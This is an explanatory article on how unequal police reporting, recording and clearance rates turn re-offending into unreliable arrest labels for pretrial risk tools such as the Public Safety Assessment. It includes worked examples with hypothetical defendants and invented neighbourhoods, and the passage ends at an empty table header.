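# Unequal police clearance rates and the arrest labels used in pretrial risk tools

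## How a later crime becomes a label for a pretrial risk tool

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score from a pretrial risk tool, a rule that estimates how likely a released defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. Researchers build and test these rules using records of past defendants. Those records show whom the police arrested again, which may differ from who committed another crime.

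Two hypothetical defendants, A and B, are both 21, charged with car theft, and have one earlier misdemeanour conviction each. A judge releases them. A month later, each robs a stranger in the street, in different neighbourhoods. Both victims call the police. A's victim can point to a camera that recorded the robber's face, and officers arrest A within the week. Nobody can identify B, and the investigation stops.

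Defendants A and B have both committed a re-offence, meaning a new crime, whether or not anyone is arrested for it. The data instead record an arrest label, which is 1 if the police arrested the person again during the follow-up period and 0 if they did not. A therefore gets a 1, and B gets a 0, the same label as a defendant who committed no new crime.

### What the tools score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is a convenient example because its formula is public. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, including the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and past convictions and missed court dates. The PSA uses these to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new criminal arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new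 violent criminal arrest. Each court system writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge can decide otherwise.

A and B can be scored by hand using the points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). At the car-theft arrest, each gets two points for being 22 or younger and one for the misdemeanour conviction. These three points convert to a 3 on the new-arrest scale. On the violence scale, each gets one point for the conviction, and neither gets the flag.

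After the robbery, A comes before a judge again. The car theft is now a pending charge, which adds three points and brings A's total to six, which converts to a score of 4. On the violence scale, the robbery charge adds two points and the pending charge adds one. A's total on that scale is now four, which is enough for the flag. Nobody rescores B, who still has a 3 and no flag.

The PSA is spreading. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that have adopted it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and more than 140 counties and cities, three of them new in 2026. New Mexico is close to statewide adoption. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 12 of its 13 judicial districts had the tool by December 2025. The main alternatives are the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), a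 revised version of it, and the pretrial part of the Ohio Risk Assessment System. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* covers validation studies of these three tools and the PSA. *National Tools*, an undated database, finds the Ohio tool in at least five states and 48 counties and the original VPRAI in at least 43 counties. Its PSA count is well below the number in *Implementing the PSA*, so its counts for the other tools may also be low.

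Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines the outcome that the new-arrest score predicts as an arrest, during pretrial release, for any offence that can carry jail or prison. Misdemeanours and felonies count equally. A citation or summons counts even if officers do not take the person into custody. No conviction is required, so a charge that prosecutors later drop still produces a label of 1. For the violent version, the offence must be on the local list of violent offences and must allegedly have happened during the release. The broader outcome does not restrict the date of the offence, so as worded it would also include an arrest for an older crime.

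The name of this outcome has changed. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) described the tool as predicting whether someone would "commit a new crime". Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) called the outcome "new criminal activity". The current name, "new criminal arrest", is the accurate one, but "new criminal activity" still appears in research. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, uses it as the name of an outcome coded 1 when police arrested or cited the defendant.

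### From the crime to the label

B's robbery could have dropped out of the data at several points, and different people control each one.

The police must first learn of the crime. The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks a large sample of US households about crimes they suffered, including those they never reported. Using its data, Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations. Some victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisals, think the police could not or would not help, or regard the matter as private or trivial. The estimates for individual types of crime are shaky. The robbery figure rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, probably in part because the survey changed and only half the usual sample answered the old questionnaire that year.

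Reporting to police also varies by place. According to the Office of Justice Programs, 38% of violent victimisations in urban areas were reported in 2020 to 2023, compared with 43% in suburban areas and 51% in rural areas. But for robbery alone, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found no statistically significant difference between urban and rural areas.

Next, an officer has to record the crime. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* that police may receive a report and never record it as a crime, or record it and investigate no further. Participating police forces send details of each recorded incident to the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS). Remrey and Tinney (2026) explain in *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* that the victim survey and NIBRS serve different purposes and cover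 similar but not identical offences. Neither can correct B's label, because the survey collects victims' accounts and does not follow defendants, and an unsolved incident in NIBRS has no arrestee attached to it.

Then someone has to identify a suspect, and an officer has to make the arrest. B's case ended at this step, as many do. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared (roughly, solved) 47.4% of the violent crimes and 17.4% of the property crimes reported to them in 2025. Even when officers have found the offender, they may make an arrest, issue a citation or let the person go with a warning. Under the PSA's definition, a citation for a jailable offence produces a 1 and a warning produces a 0.

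Finally, somebody has to match the arrest to the right defendant and dates, and this often goes wrong. Severson and colleagues received 53,268 cases from New Mexico's courts and kept 10,872 for their main analysis, in part because they could not trust the jail data from most districts. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the available logs were handwritten or badly scanned. Arrests made elsewhere can be missing entirely. For example, the court records from Harris County, Texas, that Zilka and colleagues used contain nothing from outside the county's jurisdiction.

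A new arrest affects the label only if it occurs within the follow-up window, which for a pretrial tool runs from release until the case ends. Defendants in the New Mexico sample spent an average of 114 days exposed to the risk of a new arrest. If detectives identify B six months after the robbery and the car-theft case has already ended, B's label remains 0 even though the police have solved the robbery. Some researchers use longer windows. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues followed New York City defendants for two years. Of those with a new arrest in that time, only 36% were arrested before the original case ended. The other 64% would have counted as successes under a strictly pretrial window.

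The arrest probability per crime, q, is the chance that a crime leads to the arrest of the person who committed it. It accounts for reporting and recording as well as investigation, so for crimes that depend on a victim's report it is much lower than the share of recorded crimes that police solve.

Excluding simple assault, victims or others reported 51% of violent victimisations to police in 2023 and 60% in 2024. Multiplying those shares by the FBI's 47.4% clearance rate gives a rough estimate of q between 24% and 29%. The same calculation gives about 5% for property crime. The survey and police figures cover different years and somewhat different crimes, and police clear some cases without arresting anyone, so the estimates are more likely too high than too low. They still suggest that a released defendant who commits a single robbery or burglary is more likely than not to be labelled 0.

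### Crimes that victims report and crimes that police find

Zilka and colleagues separate crimes that someone reports from crimes that police discover through their own activity, such as possession of illegal drugs and driving under the influence. Police usually learn of a robbery because the victim or a bystander reports it, while drug possession has nobody to report it. The categories overlap somewhat, since officers sometimes witness an assault and a neighbour may report a drunk driver, but q has quite different meanings for the two.

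When an officer finds drugs in someone's pocket, the officer discovers the offence, identifies a suspect and gains grounds for arrest at the same time. For drug possession, q therefore depends mostly on whether an officer was there to search, which depends on where the force sends its patrols and whom officers stop. For robbery, q depends on the victim's willingness to call the police, on witnesses and on the detectives' success. A neighbourhood with many patrols and few solved robberies could have a high q for possession and a low q for robbery, so its residents' arrest labels would overrepresent possession and underrepresent robbery.

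The PSA's broad outcome counts any arrest for a jailable offence, so it mixes crimes that have victims with offences such as drug possession and drunk driving. The violent outcome excludes possession and drunk driving, so it consists mostly of crimes with victims. Researchers also need different sources to check each kind. The NCVS is based on interviews with victims and does not measure drug use, so Zilka and colleagues used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which people report their own conduct, for drug offences and drunk driving.

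### Training and auditing with the same label

To train a tool, researchers collect old cases, note what the court knew about each defendant at the time, and attach the arrest label. They then look for factors associated with a label of 1 and give more points to those with stronger associations. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes how the PSA's developers did this with cases from hundreds of jurisdictions, looking for the strongest predictors across all of them. Severson and colleagues put the original data at about 750,000 cases.

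An audit, which courts often call a validation study, starts with defendants who already have scores. Auditors check whether those with higher scores were later labeled 1 more often, and sometimes whether the same score goes with the same rate of 1s in different groups. In New Mexico, 92% of defendants in the lowest category for new arrests got through the pretrial period without a new arrest or charge, compared with about 60% in the highest category. By this test, the tool sorts defendants reasonably well.

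But the auditors' outcome is the same kind of label that the developers used. If B is in the training data, B counts as a success, and the tool's weights shift very slightly towards treating people like B as safe. B would also count as a success in the audit data, so a low score for B would look correct. Such an audit can show that a tool predicts arrests badly, but not that arrests are a poor guide to crime. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, find that most research testing these tools for racial bias in effect treats arrest data as an unbiased measure of offending.

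### Wrong labels and missing labels

A low q does not by itself favour one group over another. If police caught one robber in four in every neighbourhood, the labels would miss many robberies, but at the same rate everywhere. Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs systematically between people or places. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) treats re-offence as the "true label" and re-arrest as its proxy, and bias arises when the gap between them is not random. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a simple model, which A and B fit exactly, where arrest depends on both what a person does and the neighbourhood, but researchers can observe only the arrest and the neighbourhood.

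Pretrial data have another defect that is easy to confuse with this one. Suppose a third defendant, C, stays in jail until trial. C cannot rob anyone in the street, so there is no arrest label to record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the defendants whom judges chose to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict, and *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) discusses methods for filling in the missing outcomes.

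C's label is missing, while B's is present but wrong, so the two problems need different remedies. If a court released every defendant, there would be no selective labels problem, but B's label would still be 0. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) encounters both problems in a single analysis of VPRAI data. Its statistical model corrects for recorded outcomes that may be mistaken, but the check of the model's predictions has to leave out everyone the court detained.

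## What a clearance rate counts

The estimate of q in the last section relied on the FBI's clearance rates, because nobody can measure q directly. The FBI's rate is a simple ratio:

clearance rate for a year = crimes cleared during that year ÷ crimes recorded during that year

Police can clear a crime by arrest or by what the FBI calls exceptional means. The FBI's 2022 rule for clearance by arrest, reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Clearance Rates for Reported Violent and Property Crimes in the US*, requires police to have arrested at least one person, charged that person and turned them over to a court for prosecution.

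Police can record an exceptional clearance without an arrest if they know who the offender is and where to find them, have enough evidence to charge them, and face some obstacle outside their control (Bocanegra, Thompson and Ursitti, 2026, *Community Cooperation and Homicide Clearance*). Examples of such obstacles in the FBI's *Offenses Cleared* include the offender's death, a victim who refuses to help the prosecution, and another jurisdiction's refusal to extradite. A prosecutor's refusal to bring charges can also qualify. According to the economist Cook (2026), in *Unsolved Shootings*, prosecutors usually refuse because the evidence is weak, so police can count a case as solved even when the prosecutor thought it too weak to bring.

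### A worked example

Suppose a small police force records ten robberies in a year. Lone robbers committed eight of them and pairs committed the other two, which makes twelve robbers. The table adds one event at a time.

| Event | Robberies cleared | Clearance rate | This year's robbers arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the lone robbers in four cases | 4 | 40% | 4 of 12 |
| The suspect in a fifth case dies before police can arrest him | 5 | 50% | 4 of 12 |
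| Police arrest a man for a robbery from two years ago | 6 | 60% | 4 of 12 |
| Police arrest one robber from one of the pairs | 7 | 70% | 5 of 12 |

Arresting the second member of that pair would bring the last column to 6 of 12 and leave the clearance rate at 70%. One arrest can also clear several crimes, such as when police tie one person to a string of robberies. For 2025, the FBI reports 508,840 violent-crime clearances nationally and estimates 413,991 violent-crime arrests. The two counts may not cover the same police forces, but clearances aren't a count of people arrested.

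The exceptional clearances in the second row are a fairly small share of clearances nationally. Cook puts them at about one in ten homicide clearances. In NIBRS data for 2024, police cleared 46.5% of fatal shootings by arrest and another 5.6% exceptionally. But a single department can rely on exceptional clearances much more, and the FBI's older published tables did not separate them from clearances by arrest. Michigan Public (2023) reported that criminologists believed some cities, including Chicago, were using exceptional clearances to modestly improve their murder figures.

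Old cases, as in the third row, can change the rate more. Oakland's homicide clearance rate for 2022 was 36%, but MPR News (2023) cites an analysis that puts it at 27% without killings from earlier years. A rate can also pass 100%, as Los Angeles's did for homicide in 2025, when it reached 101%, according to an article by The Trace, a newsroom covering gun violence, that The Philadelphia Citizen republished.

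If crime and police work stayed the same every year, the old cases that police solve this year would roughly balance this year's cases that they solve later. When crime falls, the two no longer balance, because detectives are still working through a backlog from years with more crime, while the denominator includes only the current, smaller number of crimes.

### From the clearance rate to q

The force in the example ended the year with a clearance rate of 70%. Suppose there were also ten robberies that the victims never reported, each committed by a different lone robber. That brings the totals to 20 robberies and 22 robbers. Police arrested five of the 22, or 23%. If one of those five was the wrong man, police caught four of the 22, and q is 18%.

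All of these gaps produce wrong labels. If B, the unidentified robber from the first section, had worked with a friend and police had arrested only the friend, the robbery would count as cleared but B's label would still be 0. If police had wrongly arrested another released defendant for B's robbery, the clearance rate would still go up, but that person would have a false 1 and B would keep a false 0.

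The last section's estimate of q for violent crime (24% to 29%) does not account for accomplices, wrongful arrests or arrests made after the follow-up window, which is another reason to think it is too high.

### Homicide clearance since the 1960s

The FBI's homicide clearance rate was above 90% in the early 1960s. It fell through the 1970s and 1980s and levelled off at around 60% in the 1990s. Cook gives 61% for 2014, 50% for 2021, and 60% or 61% for 2024.

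The FBI's summary report for 2025 gives clearance rates for violent and property crime but not for murder alone. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, used the FBI's monthly counts to calculate a murder clearance rate of 66.5%. Since 2021, rates calculated from those counts have been within about half a percentage point of the final figure. After the FBI released its full 2025 data, Asher (2026) wrote in *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables* that the clearance rates for murder, robbery and burglary were the highest in decades.

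The low point in 2021 is uncertain because many police forces were changing reporting systems, and the FBI warns that its crime estimates for that year are not nationally representative. Asher's figures show about 50% for 2022 as well, though, so the drop was probably real.

The clearance rate recovered by about 16 points from 2022 to 2025, but police cleared roughly a sixth fewer murders relative to population. The FBI estimates that the murder rate fell from 6.6 per 100,000 people to 4.1 over those years. Multiplying by the clearance rates gives about 3.3 cleared murders per 100,000 people in 2022 and 2.7 in 2025. Asher names the smaller number of murders as a main cause of the rise in the clearance rate. He also points to a fall in the share committed with guns, because gun murders are harder to solve, and thinks that changes in big-city policing may have contributed.

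The swings in homicide clearance are also a poor guide to clearance of most violent crime, since only about one violent crime in 80 is a murder, by the FBI's 2025 estimates. A pretrial tool's violence label depends much more on assaults and robberies than on murders. Police cleared 46.3% of violent crimes in 2004, about one point less than in 2025. That comparison doesn't show what happened between those years, and it is inexact because the FBI widened its definition of rape in 2013.

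### Were police better at solving murders in 1962?

Cook and the criminologist Ashley Mancik argued in 2024 that the long fall in the murder clearance rate, from above 90% to about 60%, happened because police became stricter about whom they arrested, and probably not because they got worse at solving murders.

Their best evidence is that the share of homicides that led to an arrest fell, but the share that led to a conviction rose through the 1990s. As an invented example, suppose police at first make arrests in 90 of every 100 homicides and courts convict someone in 40. Later, police make arrests in 60 and courts convict someone in 45. The clearance rate has fallen by a third, but more homicides end in a conviction, and the chance that an arrest leads to one has risen from 44% to 75%.

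Cook and Mancik's explanation, that arrest standards became stricter, is more convincing than the alternatives because it accounts for both the drop in arrests and the extra convictions, although nobody measured the standards directly. If murders had become harder to solve, or witnesses less willing to talk, convictions should have fallen along with arrests. Prosecutors and juries might have become readier to convict on the same evidence, which would explain the extra convictions, but the drop in arrests would then need a separate cause.

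Cook says police in the 1960s were fairly casual about whom they arrested for homicide, especially when the victim was Black. Homicides with Black victims account for almost all of the decline. Cook and Mancik suspect that police grew more careful as more poor defendants got lawyers, and began to wait to make an arrest until they had a case that would satisfy a prosecutor and a jury. Cook presents this last part as speculation. Cook and Lopez (2024) apply the same explanation to Chicago in *Explaining the Extraordinary Decline in Chicago’s Homicide Arrest Rates, 1965 to 1994*, but acknowledge that they lack direct evidence from the city.

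Asher also thinks the rates from the 1960s and 1970s "probably shouldn't be believed". The Marshall Project's *As Murders Spiked, Police Solved About Half in 2020* (2022) points out that some people convicted of murder on shoddy evidence were later exonerated, and that their cases had counted as successful clearances.

A higher clearance rate therefore doesn't always make arrest labels more accurate. A force that arrests people on thin evidence will miss fewer offenders, but it will also label more innocent people 1. Cook thinks it reasonable to suppose that arrest standards still differ between police departments. If so, two cities with the same clearance rate could have quite different mixes of false 1s and false 0s.

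### Philadelphia, Chicago and New Orleans

City rates can move much faster than the national one. Philadelphia cleared 95% of its homicides in 1984 and 41.8% in 2021, the lowest rate on record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Trace reports a rise from 45% in 2016 to 82% in 2025. The Inquirer put the 2025 rate between 86% and 91%, but that was in October, before the year had ended. A tool trained on arrests from one of these years would have learned from rather different labels than a tool trained on another.

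The Trace also tracked each year's killings separately, leaving out older cases. By the summer of 2026, police had solved 157 of the 222 homicides committed in 2025, or 71%, and 263 of the 562 committed in 2021, or 47%. By this measure the rate rose 24 percentage points, compared with about 40 on the official rate. The 24 points may understate the improvement, because detectives had four more years to work on the 2021 killings. Police and researchers credit lighter caseloads and better forensic and digital tools.

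Bocanegra and colleagues, who include a chief in the Chicago police department, give the city's official homicide clearance rate for 2025 as 71%. They report 296 homicides cleared, which implies about 417 homicides that year. Under the FBI formula they cite, the 296 can include exceptional clearances and killings from earlier years, so the rate does not mean that police arrested someone for 71% of the year's homicides.

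For 2019 to 2021, the same researchers give an average citywide clearance rate of 49.8%. Their neighbourhood rates count only first-degree murders that led to an arrest by September 2024 as cleared, but they don't specify whether the citywide average follows the same rule. Cook uses a stricter measure, the share of homicides in which prosecutors took up at least one arrest. It was 18% in 2018 and 25% in 2020. Depending on the measure, the share of killings from around 2020 that Chicago police solved could therefore be reported as about half or a quarter.

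Even the stricter measure depends on what evidence prosecutors require, which can change. Between the two years, Chicago opened centres where trained officers collect and edit video evidence for detectives. Detectives told Cook's team that prosecutors then began to expect a compilation of video clips with each arrest. If prosecutors were turning down cases they would once have accepted, the rise from 18% to 25% understates how much investigations improved.

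New Orleans has reported an even higher rate, which *How New Orleans Homicide Detectives Pushed Their Clearance Rate to 98%* (2026) attributes to fewer murders, lighter caseloads and closer work with local, state and federal partners. The article appeared in August, so the figure covers only part of 2026. If the department uses the FBI's ratio, the 98% can include murders from earlier years that were cleared in 2026, so it does not mean that detectives have found nearly every killer from this year. In a city with 50 murders so far this year, clearing five old cases would add ten percentage points.

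### Arrests that prosecutors do not take up

Cook and Audrey Vila counted arrests and prosecutions separately in a study of more than 1,000 criminal shootings in Durham, North Carolina. Of the gun homicides there between 2017 and 2021, 46% led to at least one arrest, and 42% led to both an arrest and a prosecution. For shootings that the victim survived, the figures were 16% and 11%.

So prosecutors took up about nine in ten of the homicide cases in which police had arrested someone, but only about seven in ten of the nonfatal ones. In the remaining cases, police may have arrested the wrong person, or they may have arrested the right person but had too little evidence or a victim who would not testify. The Durham figures don't show how often each of these happened. The PSA's definition would count any of these arrests if the person was on pretrial release at the time.

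A developer could require a prosecution before recording a 1. That would remove some false 1s but also turn some correct 1s into 0s. In Durham, it would leave labels for only 11% of nonfatal shootings. Requiring a conviction would be even stricter and take longer. Cook and Vila could not calculate the final conviction rate because many cases were still pending in court years later.

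## Crime type and the difficulty of solving a case

In 2022, police in the United States cleared about half of all murders but fewer than one in ten car thefts. The FBI's 2025 summary doesn't give clearance rates by offence, so the national column below uses the 2022 rates reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Clearance Rates For US Law Enforcement*. The last column comes from New York City's (2025) counts for the first three months of 2025 and includes only clearances by arrest.

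| Offence | United States, 2022 | New York City, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 52.3% | 52% |
| Aggravated assault | 41.4% | 74% |
| Rape | 26.1% | 36% |
| Robbery | 23.2% | 50% |
| Burglary | 13.0% | 38% |
| Larceny (theft) | 12.4% | 14% |
| Car theft | 9.3% | 10% |

The assault and larceny rows don't match exactly because New York's nearest categories are felony assault and grand larceny. National clearance rates have risen since 2022, from 36.7% to 47.4% for violent crime and from 12.1% to 17.4% for property crime.

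Theft and car theft come last in both columns, but the difficulty of solving any type of crime varies by place and year. New York's police made arrests in half of robbery cases, about twice the national clearance rate for 2022. In Baltimore, the robbery clearance rate rose from 35% to 44% in one year, according to *Baltimore Police's 2025 Clearance Rates Beat National Averages* (2026). Police there credit better-coordinated investigations, but robbery was also falling nationally, which may have left detectives with fewer cases each.

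Crimes also differ in how long they take to solve. According to the New York City Council, the city's 2024 clearance rate was 46% for murder and 70% for felony assault when counting only crimes reported and cleared within the same quarter. With older cases included, the rates were 82% and 79%. So New York's police seem to solve most felony assaults quickly, while many murder arrests come months later, possibly after the follow-up window has closed.

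### What makes a case solvable

Cook contrasts two killings. In one, police find a woman dead in her home after she had called them many times about her husband. In the other, a gang member shoots someone from a passing car, and any surviving witnesses know little or don't want to talk. Detectives in the domestic case have a suspect before they collect any evidence and mainly have to prove that he did it, while detectives in the drive-by shooting first have to find out who was in the car.

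When police have no known suspect, they depend on witnesses, physical evidence and video. A witness may recognise a face or remember a number plate. DNA can identify a person, and shell casings can link a gun to other shootings. Video may show where the offender came from and where they went. A quick response can help with all of these, because officers may reach witnesses before they leave and secure recordings before the camera system overwrites them.

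Several kinds of evidence can be missing from the same case. In *Treat Every Shooting Like a Homicide*, Friedman Agnifilo (2023) draws on three decades as a prosecutor to describe a hypothetical shooting after a school basketball game. A masked person in a hood fires into the crowd and wounds a young woman. The gun is a revolver, so it leaves no casings. Shop cameras capture only blurry footage of the shooter's clothes, back and the top of the head. The victim refuses to say anything, and cases like this often go cold.

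Much of the difference in clearance rates between assault and robbery is probably due to assault victims more often knowing the offender. In the FBI's counts for 2025, about 73% of assault victims knew the offender, compared with 25% of robbery victims. The assault figure includes simple assault and intimidation, so the share may be lower for serious assaults alone.

Police may also learn a victim's relationship to the offender only after solving the case, which would make offenders who knew their victims look easier to catch than they are. The relationship was unknown for about a third of robbery victims. But even if all the unknown relationships were between acquaintances in robberies and between strangers in assaults, strangers would still have robbed 41% of robbery victims and attacked only 27% of assault victims.

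Clearance rates also differ by weapon, at least for some crimes. In 2023, the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC, cleared 80% of knife homicides but 48% of gun homicides. For assaults with a dangerous weapon, the rates were 74% with a knife and 37% with a gun. For robbery, the rate was 26% with either weapon. One possible explanation is that someone with a knife has to get close to the victim and is more often someone the victim knows, while someone with a gun can fire from a car. A robber has to approach the victim with either weapon and is often a stranger.

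Victims of burglary and car theft usually don't encounter the offender. They come back hours later to a broken window or an empty parking space, and may have nothing to tell the police except when they left the house or parked the car.

### Two neighbourhoods with different crimes

Some crimes are harder to solve than others, so a neighbourhood's overall clearance rate depends on its case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases. Suppose two invented neighbourhoods, Riverside and Hillcrest, each have a combined total of 100 robberies and assaults a year, and police in each clear 25% of robberies and 50% of assaults. If most of Riverside's crimes are robberies and most of Hillcrest's are assaults, Riverside will have the lower overall clearance rate.

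| | Riverside | Hillcrest |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies cleared | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 |
| Assaults cleared | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| All crimes cleared | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Hillcrest's overall clearance rate is 15 percentage points higher, even though police clear each type of crime at the same rate in both neighbourhoods. An analyst can remove the effect of case mix by standardising the rates, which means applying each neighbourhood's clearance rates for each type of crime to the same mix of crimes. With 50 robberies and 50 assaults, police would clear 12.5 robberies and 25 assaults in either neighbourhood, so both standardised rates are 37.5%.

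Someone who used the overall rates to correct arrest labels would therefore wrongly assume that a robber is less likely to be caught in Riverside than in Hillcrest. The chance is the same in both places if victims report equally often and everything else is equal. People who mostly commit robberies would still have fewer arrests per crime than people who mostly commit assaults, wherever they live.

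The same method can test whether case mix explains the national rise in violent-crime clearance between 2022 and 2025. The FBI estimates that robbery fell from about 17% of violent crime in 2022 to 15% in 2025, while aggravated assault, which is easier to solve, rose from 70% to 73%. Applying the 2022 clearance rate for each crime type to the 2025 mix gives an overall rate of about 37.1%, only 0.4 points above the actual 2022 rate. The rest of the rise, about ten points, must have come from higher clearance rates within crime types.

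Those types are broad, so the cases within them could still have become easier to solve. Asher suggests this for murder, where the share committed with guns fell from just over 76% in 2021 and 2022 to about 72% in 2025. But the effect is probably small. In Washington in 2023, the clearance rate for gun murders was roughly 30 percentage points below that for other murders. If the national gap is the same, a four-point fall in the share of murders committed with guns would raise the murder clearance rate by just over one point, compared with the actual rise of about 16 points.

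Standardising is also limited when each of two police forces is better at clearing a different type of crime, because the choice of common mix can decide which force has the higher rate. Suppose one force clears 30% of robberies and 40% of assaults, and another clears 20% and 50%. If the common mix is 80% robberies and 20% assaults, the first force has the higher standardised rate, 32% to 26%. If it is 80% assaults and 20% robberies, the second does, 44% to 38%. Comparing the forces one type of crime at a time is more informative in such cases.

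An analyst can adjust only for differences that somebody recorded. Riverside's robbers might be masked strangers and Hillcrest's might be teenagers whom the victims know from school, but the data would list all their crimes as robberies. Cook notes that San Diego's higher homicide clearance rate doesn't show that its police outperform Chicago's if Chicago's cases are harder to solve. He and Mancik found a way to adjust for some aspects of case mix, but he thinks no adjustment is entirely satisfactory.

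An analyst who standardises by crime type can also make the opposite mistake, treating low police effort as difficulty. If police put less work into one type of crime, its clearance rate will be low. After standardising, a neighbourhood with many of these crimes would then seem to have cases that are hard to solve, even though police had neglected them.

### Fatal and nonfatal shootings

To separate the difficulty of a case from police effort, researchers need two sets of cases that are about equally hard to solve but get different amounts of police work. Fatal and nonfatal shootings come close. In 1972, the law professor Franklin Zimring found that the two were very similar in circumstances, motives and the backgrounds of the people involved. Cook concludes that a victim's survival is largely a matter of chance. Larger-calibre guns and multiple wounds make death more likely, but neither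 is closely related to the shooter's intent.

In the 2024 NIBRS data, police cleared 46.5% of 13,010 fatal shootings by arrest, compared with 31.0% of 40,937 nonfatal ones. Including exceptional clearances would make the gap slightly wider. Nonfatal shootings have the lower clearance rate even though they might be expected to be easier to solve, since the victim is alive and often knows the shooter or something about them.

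The gap is wider in several cities. In Washington in 2023, the Metropolitan Police Department cleared 48% of gun homicides and 26% of nonfatal shootings. Friedman Agnifilo found that New York's clearance rate for murders had been more than 20 percentage points above its rate for shootings since 2016, and 29 points above in one year. The national gap may be smaller partly because the NIBRS analysis defined nonfatal shootings as assaults and robberies that involved a gun and a serious injury, which could include some victims who were beaten with a gun rather than shot.

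Because of this gap, two people who did much the same thing can get different arrest labels by luck. Suppose two released defendants each shoot someone in an argument, and only one victim dies. At the national rates, police are about one and a half times as likely to make an arrest in the fatal case. If they arrest only that shooter, the other is labeled 0 because the bullet missed an artery or the ambulance came quickly.

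Boston police cleared 43% of gun murders and 19% of nonfatal gun assaults. Cook, Braga and colleagues (2019) studied the cause of this gap in *Why Do Gun Murders Have a Higher Clearance Rate Than Gunshot Assaults?* They compared the investigative resources that police put into the two kinds of case, using a quasi-experimental design, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine the groups. They found that the gap came mainly from the sustained work that detectives did on homicides after the first two days.

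The gap arose mainly while detectives kept working on the murders. This further work helped them gain the cooperation of key witnesses, and they collected and analysed more forensic evidence. If gun murders were simply easier to solve, for example because more of them had an obvious suspect, much of the gap should have appeared almost at once.

Part of the gap may still exist because some cases are harder to solve. Cook points out that a surviving victim who refuses to help can effectively end an investigation, which can't happen in a homicide. But the Boston finding about witnesses suggests that cooperation depends partly on how long detectives keep trying, so difficulty and investigative effort overlap as explanations.

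Police departments deliberately put more work into homicides. Homicide detectives have fewer cases than detectives who handle assaults, and they get higher priority for laboratory work and help from other officers. According to Friedman Agnifilo, every homicide investigation in New York takes thousands of hours of work. If the young woman in her basketball example had died, the city's specialist homicide squads would have taken the case, with the same blurry video and missing casings.

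### More detectives and better video

If effort explains much of the gap, police should be able to narrow it by investigating nonfatal shootings like homicides. Denver tried this after its police chief, Paul Pazen, decided in 2019 to put more resources into these cases. A new unit, the Firearm Assault Shoot Team (FAST), got the same support as the homicide squad and enough detectives to keep caseloads light.

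The arrest rate for nonfatal shootings rose in the unit's first year, and Cook takes this as a sign that the approach worked. The rise is encouraging, but one year of data from one city isn't enough to tell how much of it was due to the unit. Nobody has yet established whether the unit reduced gun violence. The approach is also expensive, and many departments are still struggling to replace officers who left during the pandemic.

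Boston had earlier put similar resources into homicide investigations. From 2011, the department added homicide detectives, gave them more training and supervision, and standardised how they investigated. The criminologist Anthony Braga, one of the researchers on the 2019 study, concluded that such changes can raise homicide clearance rates, even for gang and drug killings that are usually hard to solve. He both advised the department on the project and evaluated it, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

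Chicago's effort relied more on technology. In 2016, its police made arrests in 26% of fatal shootings and 5% of nonfatal ones. The city had tens of thousands of public cameras, but detectives often lacked the time, training and equipment to make full use of the footage. The first of the three video centres described in the last section opened in February 2019, and the other two opened in August. By the end of the first year, the number of pieces of video evidence had doubled.

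Cook led the evaluation with colleagues at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which had also helped to pay for the centres. Their main result was the seven-point rise between 2018 and 2020 in the share of homicides in which police made an arrest and prosecutors took up the case. At the time, a surge in shootings and the pandemic were pushing down clearance rates in other cities. If the same pressures affected Chicago, the centres may have raised the share by more than seven points.

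But the department was also adding detectives in response to the 2016 surge, and the evaluation can't fully separate their effect from the video's. Cook acknowledges that he can't prove the centres caused the rise. He also notes that researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that new technology in general makes investigations more productive.

The seven-point rise applies only to homicides. Staff at the centres worked on essentially every homicide but on fewer than half of the nonfatal shootings, so the result does not show how much video would help with nonfatal shootings, which outnumber fatal ones nationally by about four to one.

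## Victims and witnesses who do not help the police

Without video of the offender's face, detectives usually need someone to tell them who committed the crime. A victim or witness can help by calling the police, by naming or describing a suspect, and later by testifying. Researchers often call all three "cooperation", but a person may do one and refuse another, and each refusal affects arrest labels differently.

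Suppose four neighbourhoods each have 100 robberies a year, each committed by a different lone robber. In the first, 60 victims call the police and half of those cases end in an arrest. In each of the other three, victims are less willing to give one kind of help.

| | Robberies reported | Robbers arrested | Robbers prosecuted | Clearance rate | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
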